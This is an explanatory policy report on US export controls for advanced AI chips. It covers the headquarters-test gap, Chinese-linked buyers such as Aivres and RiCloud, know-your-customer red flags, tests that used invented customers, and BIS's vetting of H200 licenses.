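If sellers believed there was a gap in the headquarters test from May 2025 to May 2026, that year is a natural experiment. The test clearly applied before and after it, but was in doubt during it. If the test had been limiting purchases by Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, those purchases should have risen during that year and then fallen.

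Chinese companies were already expanding in the region before the gap. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance (TikTok's parent company) and other Chinese companies. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so this figure doesn't show how many covered chips were inside the buildings or who owned them.

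Nvidia's accounts give another rough indication. In November 2025 the company began to classify sales by the customer's headquarters instead of its billing address. Under the new method, customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion more of its 2024 billings than under the old one, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. So Chinese companies were buying a lot from Nvidia through addresses abroad while the test plainly applied, though some of this may have been graphics cards and weaker chips that need no license.

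The evidence for a surge during the gap is thin. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington institute that favors tighter controls, cites a rise in purchase orders from Southeast Asia. But the region was in a data center boom, and American companies were building there too. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) suggests that the gap could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but that figure doesn't separate Chinese subsidiaries from other buyers.

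The most often quoted figure, "hundreds of thousands" of chips, comes from Freifeld and Potkin's Reuters article *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). They attributed it to one unnamed chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge," gave no method, and wrote that the true number was unclear.

Other outlets then made the estimate look better supported than it was. Asia Times described the one source as "industry estimates cited by Reuters" and wrote that many Chinese firms had rushed to buy. Tom's Hardware credited a source who had spoken to the South China Morning Post, probably because that newspaper had carried the Reuters story. A reader of all three articles might think three groups of reporters had reached the number independently.

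In one deal reported in 2025, an Indonesian telecoms company paid about $100 million for racks containing 2,300 Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. That is about $43,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack, and at that price 200,000 chips would cost roughly $8.7 billion. Chinese companies could afford this, but purchases on that scale by their subsidiaries should be visible in import records. Yet four days after the Reuters story, Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred.

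Better data might not settle the question either. Nvidia's sales of Blackwell chips were growing during the same months, so purchases by Chinese subsidiaries could have risen along with everyone else's. If most sellers thought the test still applied, purchases might not have risen even if the test is normally effective. Chinese companies could also rent the same chips from independent operators before, during and after the gap, which gave them less reason to buy.

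A researcher could deal with some of these problems by sorting each month's imports by the buyer's ultimate parent and comparing Chinese subsidiaries with other buyers in the same country, since the boom affected both. The period after the gap is short, though, because the country-wide license requirements of November 2026 began less than six months after the guidance and affect many buyers with no Chinese owner.

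### Chips that were already installed

The BIS guidance let "bona fide operators of data centers" continue, "until further notice," to use, store, service and dispose of chips that Chinese subsidiaries already had, provided that the operators otherwise followed the regulations.

The operators needed this assurance because General Prohibition 10 forbids people to use, store, sell or service an item if they know that someone exported it in violation of US controls. If every unlicensed sale during the gap was a violation, as BIS maintains, an operator or technician who had read the guidance could have broken the law by keeping the servers running or replacing a broken fan.

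Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define "bona fide." The term presumably excludes an operator that lied to get its chips, but it is less clear whether it covers a Chinese subsidiary that bought openly from a seller who believed the gap existed. The assurance doesn't protect the seller or allow the operator to buy more chips.

FDD argues that the Commerce Department should start revoking access to chips that Chinese firms bought unlawfully. BIS could have trouble doing this to a company that relied in good faith on the agency's silence, and it can't easily retrieve servers from Johor, Malaysia. But the decision also let buyers keep whatever they gained from the confusion. A company that bought 1,000 chips in April 2026 could still be training models on them after the guidance, while a competitor that waited for a license might have none.

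### Why a sale in California is not an export

BIS limited its guidance to destinations outside the United States because its license requirements apply only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If Nvidia sells chips to a company in San Jose and the chips stay there, those requirements don't apply, even if the buyer's parent company is in Shenzhen.

The Affiliates Rule leaves the same opening for US companies, and the text of the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover computing power rented from a US data center, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

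Under General Prohibition 10, a domestic seller still may not sell chips if it knows that the buyer intends to export them illegally. But it doesn't have to find out who owns the buyer, which it would have to do for a sale to Singapore. Most of the checking begins when the server leaves the country, and is then the responsibility of the exporter, which may be the Chinese-owned buyer itself.

The table shows how the headquarters test applies to two Chinese-owned companies in California. Aivres makes servers, and RiCloud AI runs data centers. The shipments abroad and the rental are invented examples.

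| Transaction | Does the headquarters test require a license? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia delivers chips to Aivres in California | No, because nothing leaves the United States |
| Aivres ships servers to Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, because the buyer's parent has its headquarters in China |
| Aivres ships servers to a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners | Not because of ownership, but possibly if a Chinese company uses most of the computing power |
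| RiCloud ships its own servers to a data center it runs in Japan | Yes, because RiCloud's parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen |
| RiCloud rents out servers in San Jose to a Shanghai company | No, because the servers stay in the United States |

The sale to the Malaysian company matters most in practice, although the newer control on shipments to Malaysia now generally covers it. BIS also now says that the 2023 headquarters test always applied if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Few sellers seem to have read the rule that way before.

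### Aivres

Aivres was called Inspur Systems until the United States put its Chinese parent group, Inspur, on the Entity List in March 2023. Inspur is one of the world's largest server makers and is majority-owned by Shandong province. The US government says Inspur sought American technology to build military supercomputers. Aivres itself is not on the list, and CBS News found that Nvidia's website still showed it as an "elite" partner, the highest level, in November 2026.

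Accounts of Aivres's ownership differ slightly. International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a Chinese company in the Inspur group. PC Gamer, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. With only a third of the shares, Inspur might not count as the ultimate parent. But IEIT is also Chinese, so the headquarters test would cover Aivres as a buyer abroad in either case.

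From April 2024 through February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia, according to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. More than $3 billion of this was for computers containing Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The reporters worked with ImportGenius, a company that collects trade records, and examined contracts and company documents. The figure is based on recorded shipments with named recipients, so it is far better founded than the estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of chips.

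The recipients included Megaspeed and Aolani, two companies whose data centers in Malaysia serve Alibaba and ByteDance. Internal Megaspeed documents show $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia chips involving an Alibaba subsidiary and suppliers linked to Inspur, according to the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev's *Sisedokumendid paljastavad Nvidia kiipidega seotud 13 miljardi dollari äri* (2026). The total also covers other parties, so it does not measure Aivres's sales.

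The trade records don't show that Aivres broke the law. If it shipped servers to companies without a Chinese parent, and Alibaba and ByteDance only rented the computing power, most lawyers at the time would have considered this legal. BIS's newer reading makes the past shipments riskier, but the records show where the servers went and not how the operators divided up their use.

In the Indonesian deal, Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia, built 32 racks and sold them to the telecoms company Indosat. Before the sale, Aivres had helped Indosat secure a Shanghai startup, INF Tech, as a customer. PC Gamer writes that the servers then went to China, but this is hard to reconcile with its report that export control lawyers thought the deal complied with US rules. The lawyers would have been more likely to reach that view if the servers stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely. INF Tech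 said that it does no military research and complies with the controls.

Inspur's other foreign subsidiaries supplied technology to an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia, which has been shipping expensive, unlabeled servers to China. The buyer is Maginfra, a new government-owned company down the street from Inspur's headquarters. It imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, and over 1,500 of them had prices typical of high-end AI machines. Many of Maginfra's patents name inventors who had worked for Inspur.

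The trade records don't identify the chips, though, and a server's price is weak evidence of what is inside it. Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper. The US government also approved Maginfra as a buyer of Nvidia's H200 in 2026.

Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not respond to The New York Times. Nvidia said it sells to well-known partners who work with it to ensure that all sales comply with the rules. Jordan Nanos, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, said Aivres had kept Inspur's employees and offices, and asked of US officials, "Are they trying to ban them, or are they not?" Four officials told the newspaper that the government had begun looking into Aivres's business, but it was not clear how far the inquiry had got. The government has not publicly accused Aivres of wrongdoing.

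### RiCloud AI

RiCloud AI is a much newer company, and less is known about its business. It is based in San Jose and owned by Yuxing InfoTech, which is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. CBS News investigated RiCloud and Aivres in November 2026 with C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to study smuggling. RiCloud had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, ten weeks after it was incorporated. It later became a "preferred" cloud partner, which gives it priority access to advanced chips.

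Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree from the People's Liberation Army Command College. The company's chairman, Li Qiang, used to chair Global Switch, a data center company that Australia's Department of Defence dropped in June 2024 over security concerns. Nvidia should have asked about both facts, but neither shows that RiCloud has supplied the Chinese military. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. Nvidia did not answer CBS News's questions about what background checks it had done.

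RiCloud's customers include Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer with a net income of $609,000 in 2025, which agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million. CBS News describes this as a signed deal, while *The Nvidia Scandal Just Took Another Disturbing Turn* (2026), from the conservative opinion site RedState, calls it a nonbinding letter of intent, in which case the lease may never happen. Agencia did not comment to CBS News, but in February it described its move into data centers as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky.

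If each server has the usual eight chips, the lease would cover 2,400 chips with an aggregate TPP of about 130 million, more than ten times the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule requires a license for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. That rule would not apply if the servers stayed in California, but if RiCloud sent them to Taiwan and kept ownership, it would need a license under the headquarters test because its parent is in Shenzhen. Anyone checking the deal would therefore need to know where the servers will be and whether the whisky importer has its own customers for that much computing power.

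### Extending the test to domestic sales

The government could require a license for any sale of covered chips to a company with a parent in a restricted country, even inside the United States. Nvidia would then need permission to supply Aivres and RiCloud. The main advantage is that a seller with no Chinese owner would make the check at an earlier stage. Currently, Aivres has to judge whether its own exports might help Chinese companies get around the controls, even though its parent group is on the Entity List.

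BIS would probably need a new law to do this. It supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought its existing powers did not cover cloud services, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of the November 2026 rule. A sale between two companies in California is even further from an export than remote access is. Adding Aivres to the Entity List would not solve the problem either, because the list also works by restricting exports and transfers abroad.

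The effect on Chinese companies' access to chips might be small. Megaspeed and Aolani could have ordered similar servers from another maker. Chinese companies could also keep renting chips in the United States, where ByteDance is one of the top customers of Oracle and Google, according to ChinaTalk's guests. The test would not catch a smuggler without a Chinese parent company. In the two large smuggling cases that CBS News describes, prosecutors charged a California businessman and a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. Both deny the charges.

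Sellers' costs would depend on how many buyers they had to investigate. Customers headquartered in the United States made up 69 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2025. Most of the money probably comes from large companies whose owners are well known, so checking them would be cheap. The burden would be heavier for distributors with many small customers and for American startups with Chinese investors, especially while BIS has not defined "headquartered." Chinese-owned companies that use their chips lawfully in the United States would lose access to chips or have to wait for licenses. China might also retaliate, as it did after the United States tried to expand the Entity List in 2025.

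A narrower rule could require a license whenever a company with a parent in a restricted country exports covered chips, whoever the foreign buyer is. BIS could probably do this under its existing powers, because the chips would be leaving the country. The rule would have covered all of Aivres's Blackwell shipments to Southeast Asia without affecting a Chinese-owned company that keeps its servers in California. But a Chinese-owned company could still sell servers to an American front company, which could then export them under its own name.

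## Checking who stands behind a buyer

A front company works only if a seller takes it for an ordinary customer. Sellers try to avoid that mistake with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Banks have long used these checks to stop money laundering. For AI chips, the closest thing to an official procedure is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists 11 red flags, seven recommended actions and information to request from customers.

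Most of this is advice, and BIS recommends the actions mainly for new customers and for companies that rent out computing power. But a seller who ignores it takes a legal risk. BIS warns that sellers may not "self-blind," which means avoiding facts that would show they need a license.

### The steps of a check

The seller first checks that the customer exists. It asks for the company's full name, address and line of business, plus a copy of the business license if the customer is new, and compares these with the official company register. It should also confirm that the person signing the order works there by calling a number it found independently. Small mismatches can matter, such as a phone number from a different country than the customer's.

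Next the seller traces the owners up to the ultimate parent. BIS suggests asking where the customer, the end user and their parent companies are headquartered. A company register is a good starting point but weak proof. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that many public registers of owners don't require evidence. The British one has listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven." For a large order, a seller can ask for shareholder agreements and loan contracts, which are harder to fake consistently.

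A customer's history may show whether it had a business before it wanted chips. BIS tells sellers to check when a customer was incorporated, particularly if it was after October 2022, when the controls began. The seller can also ask for the names of the customer's earlier clients and call them. A company whose previous business had nothing to do with computing, like the whisky importer that agreed to lease servers from RiCloud, should be able to explain the change.

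The May 2025 guidance has almost nothing on ability to pay. BIS's older list of red flags included a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item that companies normally finance, as Kutz noted in *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (2009), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The omission seems strange, because a front company has to get its money from somewhere. If a year-old company with no revenue pays $40 million in advance, the seller should ask for its accounts and find out who lent or invested the money, since the funder may be the real buyer rather than an ordinary venture capital fund.

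The seller then checks the site. BIS recommends a visit or an independent audit, as well as a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. The seller can also check whether the building has enough power for the order. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 of them need about 5 megawatts, plus power for cooling. If the building has only 2 megawatts, at least 300 of the servers must be going elsewhere or waiting for the site to expand. BIS advises extra scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of AI servers, enough for about 1,000 of these machines.

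Finally, the seller asks whether the customer will use the chips, hold them in stock, resell them or rent them out. A reseller should name the next buyer. A cloud company should state that it won't provide the chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in restricted countries, and its own customer checks also matter. BIS also recommends a signed certificate that names everyone in the deal and rules out military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction. A dishonest buyer will sign this as readily as an honest one, but the certificate is still useful because a buyer who has signed it can't easily claim later to have misunderstood the rules.

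### The red flags

The table lists the 11 red flags in shortened form. The second column shows what each could reveal, and the third gives a harmless explanation that the seller would need to confirm.

| Red flag | What it may reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | A company set up to get around the controls | A new business in a growing industry |
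| The customer received some before then, but far more since | An established company now buying for others | Its AI business grew |
| The address is a home, the order is too big for personal use, and there is no other site | Someone lending a name to the real buyer | A founder who has not yet rented a site |
| The company has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language | An invented business, or one that hides its Chinese ties from foreigners | A young company with a poor website |
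| The installation address is unknown, or the seller can't establish where the customer or its parent has its headquarters | A hidden destination or parent | The customer is still choosing a data center |
| The named recipient is a business with no need for many AI chips, such as a freight forwarder | A stop on the way to an undeclared user | It is receiving the goods for a user that the seller has checked |
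| The customer shares an address with a company on a US restricted list, or has a similar one | A renamed or related company | They are tenants in the same tower |
| The end user's address is a law firm, virtual office or shipping company | No real operations | The company uses its lawyer's address for official mail |
| The purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a license | A sale that needs a license and doesn't have one | The seller already has the license |
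| The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Servers that will go elsewhere | The building is unfinished |
| A cloud company can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Remote use by Chinese companies | It has not signed up its customers yet |

The first two red flags together fit almost every company that buys AI chips today, since most either bought none before October 2022 or have bought many more since. They are a reason for a seller to look harder, but they don't help much in identifying which buyers are fronts. The red flags about the building are probably the most useful, because a front company can build a convincing website in a day but can't easily produce 5 megawatts of power at an address where it doesn't intend to put servers. It can still show the seller a real data center and send the chips elsewhere later.

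### Refusing or escalating

A seller who finds a red flag has to investigate it before shipping. The seller should ask questions whose answers can be checked, such as "Which utility supplies the site?" rather than "Is the site ready?" If doubt remains, the seller should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license, as BIS (2025) wrote in explaining its foundry rule. The seller can also refuse the order. Whoever decides should not earn a commission on the sale and should record the reasons for the decision.

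Escalation is expensive because most buyers who look suspicious are honest. Suppose that 10 of a seller's 1,000 customers are front companies, and that its check flags 80 percent of the fronts and 5 percent of the honest customers. It would flag eight fronts and about 50 honest companies, so only about one in seven flagged customers would be a front. A seller who refused all of them would lose a lot of good business, while one who approved them all after a friendly phone call would gain little from the check.

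### Tests with invented customers

Two groups of researchers have posed as suspicious customers to see what sellers do. Neither tested sellers of AI chips.

In the larger test, described in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed company-formation agents around the world. These businesses set up and sell companies, and international standards against money laundering require them to find out who their customers are. Posing as 21 invented consultants, the researchers said they wanted a company and asked which identity documents they would need to provide. Some customer profiles looked harmless, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the profiles at random, so any systematic difference in the replies would show how agents responded to risk.

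In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, the team made 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 agents. It received no reply to 4,365 of them, and agents refused another 747. In 1,418 cases the agent asked for identity documents, though only about half of these agents wanted certified copies. The remaining 616, or 22 percent of all replies, offered a company without asking for identification. Findley and colleagues calculate that a customer would have to approach about 11 agents, on average, to find one that would do this.

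American agents did particularly badly. Most ignored the emails, but of the 660 replies from the United States, 274 offered a company without identification. A customer would have needed more than 25 approaches on average to get such an offer in offshore tax havens, compared with about 10 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. In a second round in 2020 and 2021, the worldwide average was 10 approaches, slightly worse than a decade before, although many governments had tightened their rules since then. The pool of agents had changed, so this small decline may not reflect a real change, but there was no sign of improvement.

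The agents also hardly distinguished between risky and harmless customers, though *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) notes that they were warier of customers who looked like possible terrorist financiers. The team later tried the same approach on about 5,000 banks, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which suggests that bank staff were mostly following routines rather than weighing profit against risk.

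Chip sellers should check customers better than company-formation agents do in some ways, because a server maker can earn millions from a customer, while an agent may earn a few hundred dollars, which doesn't pay for much checking. The experiment also recorded only what agents wrote in emails, so it might have missed some who would have asked for a passport before finishing the job. But the finding about risk probably applies to chip sellers too, since a compliance department can collect every document on its list and still treat a suspicious buyer like any other.

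The experiment also bears more directly on chip sales, because smugglers use shell companies as front buyers. If a smuggler can get an untraceable company after about ten emails, a chip seller can't assume that someone else checked the owners when the company was set up.

The GAO's test was smaller but involved real goods under export controls. From May 2008 to June 2009, its investigators used a fake company with a website and a rented mailbox to approach American manufacturers and distributors. They obtained 11 of 12 kinds of sensitive item, including a switch that can detonate nuclear weapons and a gyro chip used to steer missiles. They did not buy the twelfth, an oscilloscope, because of its price, but the seller confirmed that they could have.

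Several sellers had taken some precautions. The manufacturer of the gyro chip trained its staff in export rules and hired consultants, but it accepted a false statement about the end user. The seller of an F-16 engine computer searched public records for the invented buyer and noticed nothing wrong. A distributor of night-vision equipment normally sold only to the military and police, but it signed up the fake company as a reseller. The investigators then mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for smuggling, and the boxes left the United States without inspection.

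But these purchases were domestic, and Kutz stresses that the sellers had no legal duty to check the buyer. None of the purchases cost more than $3,600, a tiny fraction of the price of an AI server. The GAO also didn't report how many sellers, if any, turned its investigators away, so the test shows that a front company can succeed but not how often. The test is much better evidence about sales of AI chips inside the United States, where a seller still doesn't have to find out who owns the buyer, than about exports of $100 million worth of servers.

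The GAO or BIS could run a better test by sending server makers and distributors inquiries from invented buyers, giving each buyer a random set of red flags, and recording which sellers asked questions. The test would be cheap because investigators could stop before anyone paid.

### When a buyer can try again

Even a good check can fail against a buyer who tries several sellers. Suppose that each seller's check catches 80 percent of front companies, so a front has a 20 percent chance of passing each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts is:

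1 − 0.8ⁿ

If a front company has a 20 percent chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, its chance of passing at least one is 49 percent in three attempts and 89 percent in ten. It needs to pass only once if the seller who accepts it can supply the whole order.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If every seller relies on the same ownership database, a front company will pass either all of their checks or none, so its chance stays at 20 percent however many sellers it tries. More realistically, some fronts are better than others. If half of them pass 35 percent of the time and the rest 5 percent, the average for one attempt is still 20 percent, but the chance of passing at least once is 43 percent in three attempts and 69 percent in ten.

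Attempts may also not be independent, because a refused buyer learns which answer caused trouble and can fix it before trying again. If its chance of passing rises from 20 percent to 30 and then 40, it has a 66 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A smuggler with enough money can also start again with a new company.

The best remedy is for sellers to learn when other sellers have refused a buyer. A seller can report a suspicious buyer to BIS, but this helps other sellers only if BIS warns them, which took well over a year in Megaspeed's case.

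### How the government vetted buyers of the H200

Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has itself been checking Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Under its rule, an applicant who wants case-by-case review must show that the exports won't delay American orders. For any given chip, the total computing power the applicant sends to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received. The applicant must also confirm that no military user will receive the chips or use them remotely.

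The other conditions are closer to a customer check. The applicant must describe the buyer's security and how the buyer screens its remote users, and list any intended remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the applicant said.

The rule requires an independent check of the chips but not of the buyer. Information about the buyer comes from the applicant, which wants to make the sale, and from the buyer itself. BIS says that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of this information, using whatever methods it chooses. It estimated that the rule would bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. This formal estimate probably covers little more than filling in the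 form, since nobody could trace a Chinese company's owners in that time.

New Matrix, which BIS approved to assemble H200 chips into servers, was one of the companies that passed. The New York Times investigated it in November 2026, in an article republished by The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). New Matrix was about 17 months old. When BIS approved it, its registered address was a compound outside Beijing where thousands of companies are registered on paper. It later changed its address to an office in an industrial park, which reporters found empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The property manager had no record of the company, and its website listed no staff.

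Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity fund that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund. None of this proves that it is one, and an assembler might do its work in a factory away from its registered office. But New Matrix matches several of the red flags BIS had given sellers a year earlier, including its age, its address and its thin online presence. BIS should at least be able to say how it resolved those red flags. According to The Insider's *NYT*, a Russian-language summary, BIS told the newspaper that it carefully vets all applications.

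Reporters found a similarly deserted office at the address of Maginfra, the government-owned company near Inspur's headquarters. Maginfra also seems to have received approval as an assembler. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called New Matrix and Maginfra "fake companies," quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). That description fits Maginfra badly, because its trade records show large server imports. A company with an empty office can still do a great deal of business for someone else, which should worry BIS more than a company that does nothing.

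Other approved buyers had real operations but possible military ties. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology partly operates from a data center owned by Range Intelligent, a cloud company that has sold services to military contractors. Some of Yindun's executives are relatives of Range's founder. A check of shareholders alone could miss these connections.

### What the licensing data show

On November 19, 2026, Mast's committee released data on the license applications. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, 26 percent of the 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military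 companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious review. But the timing weakens this criticism. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the licenses. The Pentagon had added the other three in February 2026 but withdrew the update, then formally listed them in June. The share that went to companies listed at the time was therefore about 17 percent.

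Screening for military ties still doesn't easily explain the details. Tencent, on the list since January 2025, got every chip it asked for, while Alibaba, which was not formally on it, got about 8 percent of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. BIS may have been limiting quantities, or it may have had unpublished information about Alibaba. The Commerce Department defends its decisions by pointing to the case-by-case review and security requirements in the January rule. The published figures don't include reasons, and some of the missing 2.5 million chips may have been in applications that BIS had not yet decided.

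Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "very few shipments," according to South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before halting shipments, including licensed ones. The Chinese government had also been slow to let its companies buy the chips. The halt and the delays limited the damage any bad approval could do, but neither is evidence that the vetting was good.

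### Presuming that a chip is covered

A customer check treats the buyer as legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise. For foundries, BIS has reversed this by presuming that certain advanced chips are covered by export controls.

The best-known case behind this approach involves TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. Huawei was on the Entity List, so TSMC could not knowingly make such chips for it without a license. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*, committee chairman John Moolenaar later wrote that TSMC had made nearly three million chips for "a Huawei shell company," apparently referring to this case.

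Sophgo was a real company that employed engineers and sold its own chips, so TSMC could have confirmed its address, business license and line of business without learning whom this chip was for. TSMC also needed to know how powerful the finished chip would be, and a customer can lie about that too.

BIS had tried to address this problem with red flags. From 2023, a foundry was supposed to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance threshold. A customer could order a chip just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also barred foundries from analyzing the customer's design file, and even with the file, a foundry can struggle to work out how fast the chip will be.

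The January 2025 rule instead starts from facts that foundries know. The presumption applies to processors and other logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with transistors that are not flat. Before BIS narrowed the options in November 2026, a foundry could rely on a statement from an approved or authorized designer. An approved packaging company, or a foundry outside the restricted countries, could also vouch that the transistor count was within the limit, generally 30 billion, as the Semiconductor Industry Association describes.

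An authorized designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, with no ultimate parent in a restricted country. It also had to agree to give the foundry information about its customers and chips to pass on to BIS. Sophgo could not have qualified, but a front company in Taiwan might if it hid its Chinese parent. BIS reduced that risk by requiring designers, after April 13, 2026, to have applied for full approval as well, and by limiting authorized status to 180 days from the application.

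The Semiconductor Industry Association objects that the presumption covers many harmless chips. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, as well as small batches of prototypes. It also pointed out that an approved packager had to vouch for the finished chip before the foundry could send it the parts, so the packager could only describe what it planned to make. Exempting small chips seems reasonable if the exemption excludes chips that a customer could later join together, and the association suggested a limit of that kind.

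BIS could apply the same presumption to companies that buy finished chips, so that a seller would need a license unless BIS had already approved the buyer. A front company could no longer try one seller after another until one made a mistake. But there are far more buyers of AI servers than designers of advanced chips, and new cloud companies would have to wait while BIS worked through the applications. BIS would also have to vet buyers better than it seems to have vetted New Matrix, because every seller would rely on the same decision.

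## Sales through server makers and distributors

A seller's customer check usually covers only the next buyer, but a server can be sold several times before anyone uses it. What Nvidia or a server maker knows about the final user therefore depends on what each company in between finds out and passes back.

### Why Nvidia often does not know the final user

Few customers can use a bare AI chip, so server makers such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo build the chips into servers, then test, deliver and repair the machines around the world. Distributors hold stock and give credit to customers too small for Nvidia to deal with. Nvidia's website lists almost 1,000 partner firms, more than 120 of them in China, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. The largest group in China is "solution providers," which mostly resell products after adding something of their own.

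Electronics distributors commonly send the manufacturer regular reports of what they sold and to whom. A reseller may also register a large order in advance and name the final customer to get a discount. Manufacturers use these reports mainly to set prices and forecast demand. A reseller can only report the name it was given, so if a front company placed the order, Nvidia gets the front company's name.

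How much Nvidia and its server makers know about each other's sales has become an issue in court. Morales (2026) reported in *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew* that Super Micro's shareholders claim its former chief growth officer, Cenly Chen, must have known about illicit sales to China. Chen is married to Jay Puri, an outgoing Nvidia vice president. The suit also makes claims about what the two companies knew from chip allocations and serial numbers. The claims are unproven, and Super Micro denies that Chen had a role in allocating chips.

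Nvidia can still put a lot of pressure on its partners because they need its chips. In November 2026, it had Dell and Super Micro stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports*. It had also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

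That condition is easy to check against a company's accounts, but it allows a lot of use by Chinese companies. If revenue is proportional to chips, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. Those chips would have an aggregate TPP of about 78 million, more than six times the level at which the November 2026 rule requires a license.

### Who is responsible for each sale

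Each company is responsible under US law for its own exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A distributor in Singapore that sells servers on to Malaysia must therefore do its own check, even though it is a foreign company and may never have dealt with Nvidia. Neither the distributor nor the server maker can shift this duty to the next buyer by contract.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made server containing American chips can fall outside US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers can't rely on this rule under the new data center control if they know the servers are for a prohibited use. The control also applies to later owners who had no part in the original sale.

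### What a contract can require

A server maker can demand more than the law requires, since it can refuse to supply a buyer who won't agree. Its contract can name the final customer and the building where the servers will be installed, and forbid resale without its written consent. It should also require the buyer to include the same terms in any later sale, because a contract generally binds only those who sign it. If a distributor resells the servers without consent, the server maker can sue the distributor but usually not the new buyer.

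Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, smuggled Nvidia chips to China after acknowledging in writing that controlled products had to stay in the United States unless he had a license, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. His company, Hao Global, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of them reached China. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty. His written acknowledgment probably made it harder for him to claim he didn't know the rules.

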